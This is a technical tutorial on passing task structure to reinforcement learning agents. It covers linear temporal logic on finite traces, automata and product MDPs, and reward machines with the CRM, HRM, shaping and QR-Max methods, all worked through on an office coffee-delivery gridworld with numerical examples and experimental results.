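# Communicating task structure to reinforcement learning agents: reward machines, restraining bolts, shields and instructions

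## What a reward signal leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method in areas including game playing and robotics.

The programmer who writes a reward function usually has a whole task in mind, with ordered steps and a few things that must not happen, but the agent receives only a number. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, see little reason for this. An agent may have to discover how its environment responds to its actions, but the programmer has already written down the reward function and could show it to the agent.

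A designer can communicate more of the task to the agent in several ways. The designer can write the reward as a finite-state machine and let the agent use the machine's structure. A monitor can give extra rewards and report progress, a filter can block dangerous actions, and a budget can cap some kind of harm. The agent can also receive the instruction as an input. These techniques share a few ideas, and an example of one office errand is enough to introduce them.

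### An errand in an office

The office gridworld used by Toro Icarte and colleagues is a floor plan divided into square cells. The agent's task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations. It moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by entering a cell with a coffee machine, delivers it by entering the office, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). Breaking a decoration also ends the episode but earns 0, as does every other step.

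The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S (here, the cell where the agent stands), a set of actions A (the four moves), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition from s to s′, and a discount factor γ, at most 1. The agent knows neither p nor r in advance. A policy is its rule for choosing an action: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A good policy makes the expected discounted return as large as possible, that is, the expected value of

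r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and a delivery on the twentieth step about 0.14. Discounting makes the agent prefer the short route.

Q-learning is the standard textbook algorithm for finding such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

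Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a learning rate. If α = 0.5 and the entry for stepping into the office starts at 0, the first three deliveries raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The entry for the preceding step also starts to rise, because its correction contains γ times the best entry of the next cell, so value gradually spreads backwards along the route. The agent sometimes moves at random to keep exploring; in Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid experiments, it did so one time in ten. If it keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, the table converges to an optimal policy.

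### One step, two rewards

That guarantee applies to MDPs, and the errand as it stands is not one. In an MDP, the reward may depend only on the current transition. But when the agent steps from the corridor into the office, the reward is 1 if it has already visited a coffee machine and 0 if it has not, even though the starting cell, the move and the resulting cell are the same in both cases. No function r(s, a, s′) can return both values. A reward that depends on the history in this way is called non-Markovian.

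A corridor of three cells is enough to put numbers on the damage. The coffee machine is at the left end, the office at the right end, and the agent starts in the middle. The best plan is left, right, right. The reward arrives on the third step, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. But this plan takes two different moves in the middle cell, left before the coffee and right after it, and a policy that sees only the current cell cannot tell the two situations apart. If it always goes left from the middle, it shuttles between the middle and the coffee machine forever. If it always goes right, it keeps turning up at the office empty-handed. Either way it earns 0. It does better by choosing at random: if it goes left from the middle with probability p, its expected return is

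γ²p(1 − p) / (1 − γ² + γ⁴p(1 − p))

This is largest at p = ½, where it is about 0.57, so an agent without memory does best in this corridor by tossing a coin.

Q-learning will not learn even the coin toss, because it ends by picking the action with the highest entry. The entry for "right, from the middle" moves towards 1 after some visits and towards a smaller number after others, and the value it fluctuates around depends on how often the agent had coffee while exploring. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same failure in a robot that should make coffee on request. Depending on how common requests are and how much a cup costs to make, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, whether or not the user asked for it.

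An agent could instead be given a memory, such as a recurrent neural network that carries a summary of everything it has observed, and left to discover that coffee matters. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested this on a harder problem than the office, because part of the environment is hidden as well. The agent must find an invisible path by probing, and each wrong step sends it back. With a reward only for finishing, five kinds of network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of evaluation episodes, against 6 per cent for a network without memory. When the agent received a reward of 0.1 for each advance along the path, two of the networks with memory rose to 75 and 67 per cent and the weakest of the five to only 26, while the network without memory succeeded in 5 per cent. Memory was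 necessary in this test, but most of the improvement came from a reward related to what the network had to remember.

The more direct remedy is to put the missing fact into the state. One extra variable, "has coffee", would make the errand an ordinary MDP again. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) sets out the general problem, also using coffee as an example: a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The paper points out that adding the right variables by hand takes "considerable cleverness" when the task is complicated, especially if the state space is to stay small. Listing a reward for every history is impossible because there are infinitely many. The paper's solution is to write a few formulas in a temporal logic, attach a reward to each, and let an algorithm work out what the state has to record. The paper deals with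 planning, where the transition probabilities are known, but the method has carried over to learning almost unchanged.

### Events, labels and traces

The recipe starts with choosing a vocabulary of events, or propositions, which are named facts that are true or false at each step. For the errand, three are enough: c (the agent is at a coffee machine), o (it is at the office) and d (it is on a decoration). A labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes a transition and returns the set of events that are true at it. In the gridworld, a trivial program can do this by looking up what the new cell contains, while a real robot would need some sort of detector.

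The trace is the sequence of sets that L returns over an episode. In the three-cell corridor, the best plan produces the trace {c}, ∅, {o}, where ∅ marks a step when nothing of interest happens. An agent that tries the office first and then does the errand properly produces {o}, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o}. The trace contains none of the building's geometry, so a specification over traces can be reused in any other building once someone supplies a labelling function for it.

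### Four formulas about the office

Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about sequences. Computer scientists first used it to specify programs that run forever. Episodes end, so the version that matters here is LTLf, the same logic over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it. Its formulas consist of events, the connectives "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), and two operators that refer to time:

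- X φ ("next") is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.

Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ and means that φ is true now or at some later step of the trace. G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ and means that φ is true at every step from now to the last. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

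Here are four formulas about the office, with the two traces above and a third in which the agent visits the office and then breaks a decoration.

| Formula | Meaning | {c}, ∅, {o} | {o}, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o} | {o}, ∅, {d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F o | the agent reaches the office at some point | yes | yes | yes |
| G ¬d | it never steps on a decoration | yes | yes | no |
| ¬o U c | it gets coffee, and stays out of the office before then | yes | no | no |
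| F (c ∧ F o) | it gets coffee and after that reaches the office | yes | yes | no |

The last two formulas are easy to confuse. An agent that visits the office, gets coffee and then returns to the office has completed the errand and satisfies F (c ∧ F o). But it violates ¬o U c, which forbids entering the office before getting coffee. A designer who picks the wrong formula will train an agent whose behavior is slightly but persistently wrong.

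People who learned the logic over infinite traces can also misread formulas over finite ones. Over an infinite trace, G F o means that the agent keeps returning to the office. De Giacomo and Vardi show that over a finite trace it means only that the agent is in the office at the last step, because every step, including the last, must have an office visit at or after it.

### From a formula to an automaton

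The whole errand is the formula G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o). Rewarding it during an episode requires keeping track of what remains to be satisfied, which a finite automaton can do. One can build the automaton by hand by working out, after each step, which formula the rest of the trace must satisfy. Each event in the formula becomes true or false according to the step's label. F φ becomes "what is left of φ, or F φ", and G φ becomes "what is left of φ, and G φ".

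Call the full formula q0 and suppose the first label is {c}. G ¬d stays because the agent broke nothing. Since c is true, F (c ∧ F o) becomes F o ∨ F (c ∧ F o). This simplifies to F o because any trace that satisfies F (c ∧ F o) also satisfies F o. The result, G ¬d ∧ F o, is a new formula and therefore a new state, q1. If the first label were {o} instead, c would be false and the full formula would stay the same, so visiting the office without coffee leaves the automaton in q0.

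From q1, the label {o} satisfies F o and leaves only G ¬d, the state q2. The label {d} makes G ¬d false in any of these states, and no later event can repair that, so there is a dead state q3. No further formulas turn up. Since a cell of the grid contains at most one thing, four labels cover every case:

| State | Still to satisfy | ∅ | {c} | {o} | {d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o) | q0 | q1 | q0 | q3 |
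| q1 | G ¬d ∧ F o | q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| q2 | G ¬d | q2 | q2 | q2 | q3 |
| q3 | false | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 |

A state is accepting if its remaining formula is true when no more steps follow. At that point an "always" formula is true and an "eventually" formula is false, so q2 is the only accepting state. The automaton accepts a trace if the trace ends in an accepting state, which happens exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

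Software does this conversion routinely. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, list several converters and work through a larger errand, coffee and mail in either order, for which the machine has six states. Other machines can be much larger. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, convert the formula to a nondeterministic automaton, which may be exponentially larger than the formula, and then to a deterministic one, which may be exponentially larger again. They add that the result is manageable in most cases. Bacchus and colleagues had used a logic that refers to the past, with operators such as "once" and "since". De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that this avoids one of the two exponential increases, but only if the specification is written in the past-looking logic from the start,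 because translating between the two logics itself takes a lot of computation.

### The product MDP

What remains is to run the automaton alongside the environment. The product MDP has pairs (s, q) as its states, with s the agent's cell and q the automaton's state. The actions are the same as before. If δ is the automaton's transition table, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

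p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is 1 for a transition that takes the automaton from q1 to q2, and 0 for any other.

This reward is Markovian once q is part of the state, because the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the label of the current step, and the reward depends only on those two automaton states. In the corridor, the middle cell is now two states, so two table entries that can settle replace the one that could not. From (middle, q0), the optimal values are 0.81 for going left and about 0.66 for going right. From (middle, q1), they are 0.81 for left and 1 for right. Choosing the action with the larger value at each step gives left, right, right.

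The exact timing of the reward matters. Brafman and colleagues give it at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. If the office episode continued after delivery, an agent that stayed in q2 would then receive 1 per step for doing nothing further. Ending the episode at delivery, or giving the reward only on entry to q2, avoids this. Earlier, Bacchus and colleagues wrote different formulas for rewarding a goal each time it holds, only once, or at most once every k steps.

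Any policy for the product can be used in the original problem by running the automaton over the history, and it earns the same rewards there. The converse also holds. Brafman and colleagues prove this for planning, and *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses it for learning. Q-learning does not apply to rewards on traces, but it does apply to the product. Nobody has to construct the product explicitly, because the agent only needs to receive the automaton state q along with the environment state s at every step.

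If the agent does not receive q, it must again choose at random in the corridor, even if the reward is correct. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) treats that case as a problem with hidden state, which its method does not cover. If the environment itself is partly hidden, q may not be enough. For q to be enough, according to Malegaonkar and colleagues, the earlier history must not help to predict the next observation and reward once the current observation, q and the action are known.

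Learning in the product also takes more experience. The product has |S| × |Q| states, where |Q| is the number of automaton states, and plain Q-learning treats each as unrelated to the others. What the agent learns about the corridor while in q0 does not help it in q1, even though the corridor is the same. Trapasso and colleagues observe that the transition probability splits into two factors, one for the environment, which does not involve q, and one for the automaton, which does not involve the action. An algorithm with access to that structure can learn each factor once.

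### Where an outsider can act

In all these cases, someone other than the agent chose the events, wrote the formula and ran the automaton. That person can influence the learner at four points.

The most obvious way for an outsider to tell an agent about a task is through the reward. The outsider can reward delivery, give a smaller reward for picking up the coffee, or subtract reward for a broken decoration. The outsider can also define a cost, a second number separate from the reward, and limit its expected total. None of this requires a model of how the environment works, because the outsider only has to judge what has already happened. But because the feedback comes after the event, the agent will normally have to break some decorations before it learns not to.

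Adding q to the agent's observations raises the best achievable return in the corridor from 0.57 to 0.81, without changing any reward or forbidding any action. De Giacomo and colleagues use an outside monitor that both gives extra rewards and adds to the agent's observations, because extra rewards for an ordered task are of little use to an agent that cannot observe which stage it has reached.

An outsider can also change which actions are available. Brafman and colleagues' definition of an MDP allows for this by including a set A(s) of the actions that apply in state s. Removing "east" from the actions available in the cell west of a vase protects the vase from the first episode on. To do this, the outsider must know beforehand where "east" leads, which it doesn't need to know to give rewards or report q.

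Finally, the policy can take the task description as an input. It becomes π(a | s, φ), where φ is a formula or an English sentence, and the agent trains on many different φ. Toro Icarte and colleagues set four tasks in their office environment: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol cells A to D, in each case without breaking anything. Such a policy could switch between these tasks when the description changes. It might also carry out a fifth task it never practised, such as taking the mail to cell B, but no convergence theorem for Q-learning covers that case, and success depends on how well the trained network generalises.

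## Reward machines and the algorithms that exploit them

A reward machine is an automaton that the designer gives the learner in full, so that the learning algorithm can use its transitions and rewards directly. In the office errand, a monitor could instead run the automaton and pass the agent only its current state and a reward. The agent would then observe which stage it had reached, but it would still have to find out by trial which events lead to the next stage and which are rewarded, even though the designer specified both before training. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018, and their longer journal paper compares several algorithms that exploit them.

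### The coffee errand as a reward machine

A reward machine consists of:

- a finite set U of states, including an initial state u₀;
- a finite set F of terminal states, separate from U;
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next state from the current state u and the set σ of events that are true at this step;
- a reward function δᵣ(u), which assigns to each state in U an ordinary reward function over transitions (s, a, s′).

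At each step, the labelling function maps the transition (s, a, s′) to a set of events σ. The agent receives the reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ). The episode ends when the machine reaches a terminal state in F. If F is empty, the task never ends.

A simple reward machine outputs a number, δᵣ(u, σ), whereas the general version outputs a function. The simple version is enough for the coffee errand, with the same events c, o and d as before.

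| State | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | d | end | 0 |
| u₀ | c and not d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | d | end | 0 |
| u₁ | o and not d | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

On the trace {c}, ∅, {o}, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁, stays there for a step, and ends the episode with a reward of 1. An agent that tries the office first, then fetches coffee and steps on a decoration, produces the trace {o}, ∅, {c}, {d}. The machine stays in u₀ for two steps, moves to u₁, and ends the episode at the decoration, giving a reward of 0 at all four steps.

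The general version is necessary when the reward depends on something the events leave out. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot receives a small penalty at every step for the force it applies to its joints. The penalty depends on the action, so the machine has to output a function. Any ordinary Markovian reward function is a reward machine with one state, so a designer using the format can still express any such reward. However, the machine's memory is finite, so it cannot keep an unbounded count.

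### Reusing one step at every stage

The simplest way to learn from a reward machine is to run Q-learning on the product MDP, with one table entry Q(s, u, a) for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this as their baseline. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the product MDP and keep its guarantees, but each Q-learning step updates only the entry for the machine's current state.

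Their main improvement, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), takes one real step and computes what it would have meant in every other machine state. Return to the three-cell corridor, and suppose the agent goes right from the middle, into the office, before it has coffee. The label is {o}, so the machine stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. Had the machine been in u₁, the same step with the same label would have ended the episode with a reward of 1. CRM gives both versions to the learner:

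| Experience | Cell | Machine state | Action | Reward | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | middle | u₀ | right | 0 | office, u₀ |
| counterfactual | middle | u₁ | right | 1 | end |

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero, the counterfactual experience raises Q(middle, u₁, right) to 0.5. After three such trips the entry is 0.875, even though the agent has never carried coffee. When the agent first fetches coffee and walks back to the middle, the entry for the step back rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875, about 0.39. With the baseline, that entry would stay at 0 until after the first delivery.

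In general, each real transition (s, a, s′) with label σ yields one experience for every state ū in U:

(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, σ))

The extra experiences are valid because the probability of reaching s′ depends on s and a, not on the machine state. A real sample from one machine state is therefore equally good for all of them, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning also covers CRM. The argument fails if the dynamics change with the stage of the task. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) considers an agent that must predict which phase its environment is in. If the prediction is wrong, counterfactual updates spread a sample from the wrong dynamics to every machine state of the predicted phase. The same problem would arise in the office if a full cup made the robot slip more often and the environment state did not record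 the cup.

CRM requires an off-policy learner, one that can learn from actions chosen by another policy. Q-learning is off-policy, and so are its variants that replace the table with a neural network. These variants store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so CRM adds its counterfactual experiences to the buffer.

An older method from the same group, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps a separate function Q_u(s, a) for each machine state u. With tables, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one small network per machine state, while CRM trains one large network that takes u as an input. In a test with coloured balls in a box, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's six-layer networks with 64 units per layer. CRM is much easier to add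 to existing software, and Toro Icarte and colleagues found it unclear how to combine QRM with the algorithm they used for continuous actions.

CRM resembles hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt to reach a goal as a successful attempt to reach the place where the agent ended up. Hindsight replay can produce a policy that handles goals it never trained on, but CRM cannot yet produce a policy that handles new reward machines. Reward machines can, however, describe tasks that a goal state cannot, such as reaching a place while avoiding certain objects, or running in a loop. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines the two methods for continuous control. It adds one counterfactual copy of each recorded trajectory per automaton state, then applies hindsight relabelling to the real and counterfactual trajectories. For each recorded trajectory, this gives twice as many artificial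 trajectories as there are automaton states.

Counterfactual experiences also help with tasks that have time limits. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines and generates these experiences by changing the clock readings and delays, but not the machine state. In one test, a taxi had to pick up a passenger, pass a green location and reach the destination within several time limits. In another, an agent had to cross a frozen lake slowly and reach three goals in a fixed order. In both, the counterfactuals raised the return significantly and shortened the episodes.

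### A policy for each edge of the machine

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into smaller ones and trains a policy for each. The usual unit is an option, which has a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method, HRM, every edge of the reward machine becomes an option.

The reward machine for bringing both coffee and mail to the office has four states besides the end: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, and both. Two edges lead from "nothing collected" to other states, one leads out of each of the other three, and each of the four has an edge back to itself. With one option per edge, that makes nine options. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for edges that return to the same state or lead to a failed ending.

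A high-level policy picks an option, such as "get the mail", from those that start at the current machine state. The option's own policy then chooses actions until the machine changes state. This policy trains on the machine's reward plus a bonus when the machine follows the intended edge, and a designer can set a penalty for when it leaves the state by a different edge. In the grid experiments, the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0. Every real step trains all the options because the algorithm can compute the reward each would have received for that step. When an option ends, the high-level policy updates its estimate with the discounted reward collected while the option ran.

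The bonus gives the agent something to learn from long before it completes the whole task, but it also makes the options short-sighted. Suppose one coffee machine is two steps from the start, and the whole route to the office through it takes twelve steps. Another machine is four steps from the start, but the whole route through it takes only eight. With γ = 0.9, the discounted bonus is 0.9 for the near machine and about 0.73 for the far one, so the option "get coffee" goes to the near one. The discounted reward for the delivery is about 0.31 through the near machine and 0.48 through the far one, so the far machine is the better choice for the whole task. The high-level policy cannot correct this, because it can choose "get coffee" but not which machine the option visits. HRM can therefore converge to a suboptimal policy even with a tabular representation and unlimited experience.

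### Intermediate rewards computed from the machine

Reward shaping means paying the agent for progress before it finishes the task. Done carelessly, it changes the task, since an agent may find it profitable to collect progress payments and never finish. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r with

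r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ automatically from a simple reward machine. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent could make any event happen in a single step, and calculate the best return from each state. For the coffee errand with γ = 0.9, this is 1 in u₁, because delivery is one event away, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in u₀, and 0 at the end. They then take the negatives as potentials: Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ(end) = 0. The agent receives the following rewards:

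| State and event | Original reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, nothing happens | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| u₀, picks up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| u₀, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁, nothing happens | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| u₁, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| u₁, delivers | 1 | 0 + 1 | 2 |

These numbers look odd. Waiting earns slightly more with coffee than without it, which is the intended incentive, but breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1. The optimal policy nevertheless stays the same, as one can see by adding up the shaping terms over an episode of T steps. Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, once as the next state and once as the current state, and the sum collapses:

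[γΦ(u₁ₛₜ) − Φ(u₀)] + γ[γΦ(u₂ₙ𝒹) − Φ(u₁ₛₜ)] + … = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(u₀)

Here u₁ₛₜ and u₂ₙ𝒹 are the machine's states after one and two steps. The final potential is 0, so shaping adds exactly −Φ(u₀) = 0.9 to the return of every episode. In the corridor, the best plan now earns rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2, for a return of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.71, which is the old 0.81 plus 0.9. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step has a return of 0.9. If it waits two steps and then breaks one, its return is 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9. If it waits forever, its return is 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Without the 0.9 added to every episode, each of these failures has a return of 0, as before.

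A lower potential for the broken decoration would remove the strange reward, but then γᵀΦ(final state) would differ between episodes and could change which policy is best. Flipping the sign of the potentials would not change the best policy, by the same sum. The agent would then receive −0.09 or −0.1 for waiting, −0.9 or −1 for breaking a decoration, and 0 for each of the pickup and the delivery.

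The proof covers only the optimal policy, not the speed of learning. An agent whose table starts at zero immediately gets the 0.9 for breaking a decoration but learns the equal value of waiting only over many updates, so for a while breaking the decoration looks attractive. The potentials also don't depend on the building's layout. A coffee machine next to the agent and one at the far end of the floor count as equally close because both are one event away.

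### Grids, bouncing balls and a running robot

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods in four environments. In the office, the agent rotated through the four delivery and patrol tasks, changing task after each episode. They ran every method 60 times and measured the average reward per step as a fraction of what an optimal policy earns. This measure is easier to interpret than discounted return. If the optimal route takes 100 steps and an agent takes 104, the agent scores 0.96, but its discounted return with γ = 0.9 would be 0.66 of the optimum.

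CRM quickly learned to do all four office tasks optimally and far outperformed the product baseline. HRM improved faster at first but settled on policies that were slightly too slow, which is consistent with its short-sightedness. Shaping helped both the baseline and CRM but made HRM worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues could not explain why. When the agent had only one task, coffee and mail together, CRM still performed best, but by a smaller margin. Its advantage was probably larger with four tasks because each step also produced counterfactual experiences for the other three tasks' reward machines.

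The second environment was a Minecraft-like grid where the agent gathers raw materials and makes objects. The experiments covered ten tasks and ten random maps, with six runs per map. Each task requires between two and five events before the agent receives any reward. Q-learning on the product made almost no progress, and it trailed the two methods that use the machine's structure by much more than it did in the office environment.

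The third environment, water world, is a box of bouncing coloured balls. Their positions and speeds are continuous, so neural networks replaced the tables. The agent had to touch balls in given orders, sometimes without touching any other colour in between. Over ten maps with two runs each, CRM again learned the best policies. Shaping lowered the performance of every method when the methods trained on all ten tasks together. The proof that shaping is harmless assumes that the learner ends up with correct values, which isn't guaranteed with a neural network.

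The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, where each action is a set of forces. Its first task was to run back and forth between two points, A and B, as often as possible in 1,000 steps, for a reward of 1,000 per lap. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent with CRM completed about 9 laps by the end of training and the agent with HRM about 6. The HRM agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the CRM agent learned to brake beforehand. The baseline did no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days to compute.

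Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second HalfCheetah task to suit HRM and be hard for CRM. The runner had to reach a distant point F, passing B, C, D and E on the way, and the machine was a chain of six states that gave a reward only at the end. HRM rewards the agent at each point along the chain, and running at full speed to the next point is also the right way to reach F. Its policies reached F in under 90 steps, while CRM's took about 120 in some runs and were unreliable in others. Counterfactual experiences are useful when an agent attempting one stage sometimes does what another stage would have rewarded, as happens constantly in the lap task. On the chain, a runner near the start never does anything that any machine state rewards, so relabelling its experience adds no reward.

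The saving in experience costs computing time, because CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM one per edge, where the baseline makes one in total. The average times per run, without shaping, were as follows:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
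| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

With ten tasks on the Minecraft-like grid, a run with CRM takes about 38 times as long as one without. When a simulator can produce steps with very little time or computation, CRM loses part of its advantage, although the baseline still did poorly in the lap task when given more steps. On a physical robot, each step takes time and wears out parts, so extra computation is preferable to extra steps. CRM's updates are also independent of each other, so they can run in parallel.

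### How many steps the machine saves

All the methods so far learn values directly from experience. A model-based learner instead estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them, so it can use the reward machine in another way. Trapasso and colleagues built such a learner, QR-Max, on an older algorithm called R-Max. R-Max counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and assumes that the action leads to the best possible outcome until that count reaches a threshold. The agent therefore seeks out whatever it has not tried often enough.

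On the product MDP, R-Max has to do this separately for every machine state. QR-Max keeps one set of environment transition counts for all machine states and counts machine transitions separately. It needs to observe each machine transition only once because the machine is deterministic. On a grid with 100 cells, 4 actions and 6 machine states, with the threshold of 39 that Trapasso and colleagues used, R-Max needs up to 100 × 6 × 4 × 39 = 93,600 samples, while QR-Max needs up to 100 × 4 × 39 + 100 × 6 = 16,200. A variant called QR-MaxRM also receives the machine's transition function and adds counterfactual experiences.

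Trapasso and colleagues compared these with QRM on enlarged versions of the office, with actions that sometimes fail. They counted the steps until the agent's policy was statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one, averaged over ten runs:

| Map | QRM | R-Max | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, letter and coffee | 162,040 | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| Office, 12 × 9 | 225,140 | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
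| Maze, 15 × 15, two coffee machines | 9,910,340 | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

In the maze, coffee from the nearby machine is worth 1 and coffee from a distant one is worth 1,000. QRM learned to fetch the less valuable coffee and kept doing so for millions of steps. Much of the gap comes from planning and deliberate exploration, not from better use of the reward machine, since plain R-Max, which ignores the reward machine's structure, also beats QRM on two of the three maps. The last two columns isolate the value of knowing the transition function more cleanly, and they show a saving of a factor of 3.5 to 8. The grids are small, and the algorithm's full guarantee holds only for discrete states and actions.

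Theoretical work also favours algorithms that exploit the machine's structure. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) bounds the regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. The bound for its algorithm adds a term for the environment to a term for the machine, whereas the bound for a learner that ignored the structure would contain the product of the two. A related bound in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) does not include the number of machine states. Both papers cover machines with random transitions.

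### Who decides the order of the subgoals

A designer who cannot say exactly when each stage is complete can still tell the agent what the stages are. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) did this with short lists of names, called sketches, and invented the Minecraft-like grid to test them. The sketch for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed", and for making sticks it is "get wood, use workbench". The learner is not told what "get wood" means. There are no events and no rewards for subgoals, only a reward at the end.

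Each name gets its own small policy, which chooses either an ordinary action or a STOP action that hands control to the policy for the next name on the list. Every task whose sketch contains "get wood" uses the same policy for it. Because that policy has to be a useful first step towards both planks and sticks, training pushes it towards fetching wood. Training starts with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones once the agent does well, because a randomly acting agent almost never completes a task with four or five stages. Andreas and colleagues report that this outperformed methods that had to discover the subtasks unaided.

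A designer has less to specify with a sketch than with a reward machine, since a sketch requires no labelling function. But a reward machine advances when an event occurs, while a sketch advances when the current policy chooses to stop, with no check that the agent has completed the subtask, such as getting wood. A sketch also imposes a single order on the subtasks. To make a bridge, the agent must get iron and wood, in either order, and then use the factory. A sketch has to specify which material comes first, even if the other order is shorter on a particular map. When Toro Icarte and colleagues turned the ten tasks into reward machines, they removed every unnecessary ordering constraint.

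A reward machine's designer can still build in an unnecessary restriction. The convergence theorems guarantee a policy that is optimal for the machine, which may be worse than the best way of doing the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, avoid this by generating the machine from a description of what each high-level action requires and achieves. In their example, the agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. A planning algorithm finds every partial-order plan, which is a set of actions with only the necessary ordering constraints. It finds one plan for each type of bridge, and each plan lets the agent collect the two materials in either order.

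The states of the resulting machine are all the partial histories that can occur under any of the plans, plus a goal state. The machine for the bridge task has nine states, while one that prescribes wood, iron and factory in that order has four. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the fastest route is the best. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this machine is at least as good as one for a machine built from a single partial-order plan, which in turn is at least as good as one for a single fixed sequence. The policy is optimal for the task itself if the description includes everything the fastest route requires, but an agent whose description omits grass cannot learn about rope bridges.

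They tested this with three tasks on a larger, 41-by-41 version of the Minecraft-like grid, using ten maps per task and 10 million training steps. The agent with the permissive machine ended with the highest reward in all three tasks, followed by agents with one partial-order plan and then by those with a fixed sequence. On one map where the task was to get gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine fetched the gem in 60 steps. An agent whose machine allowed only gold via a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one whose machine required an iron bridge had not learned to finish the task.

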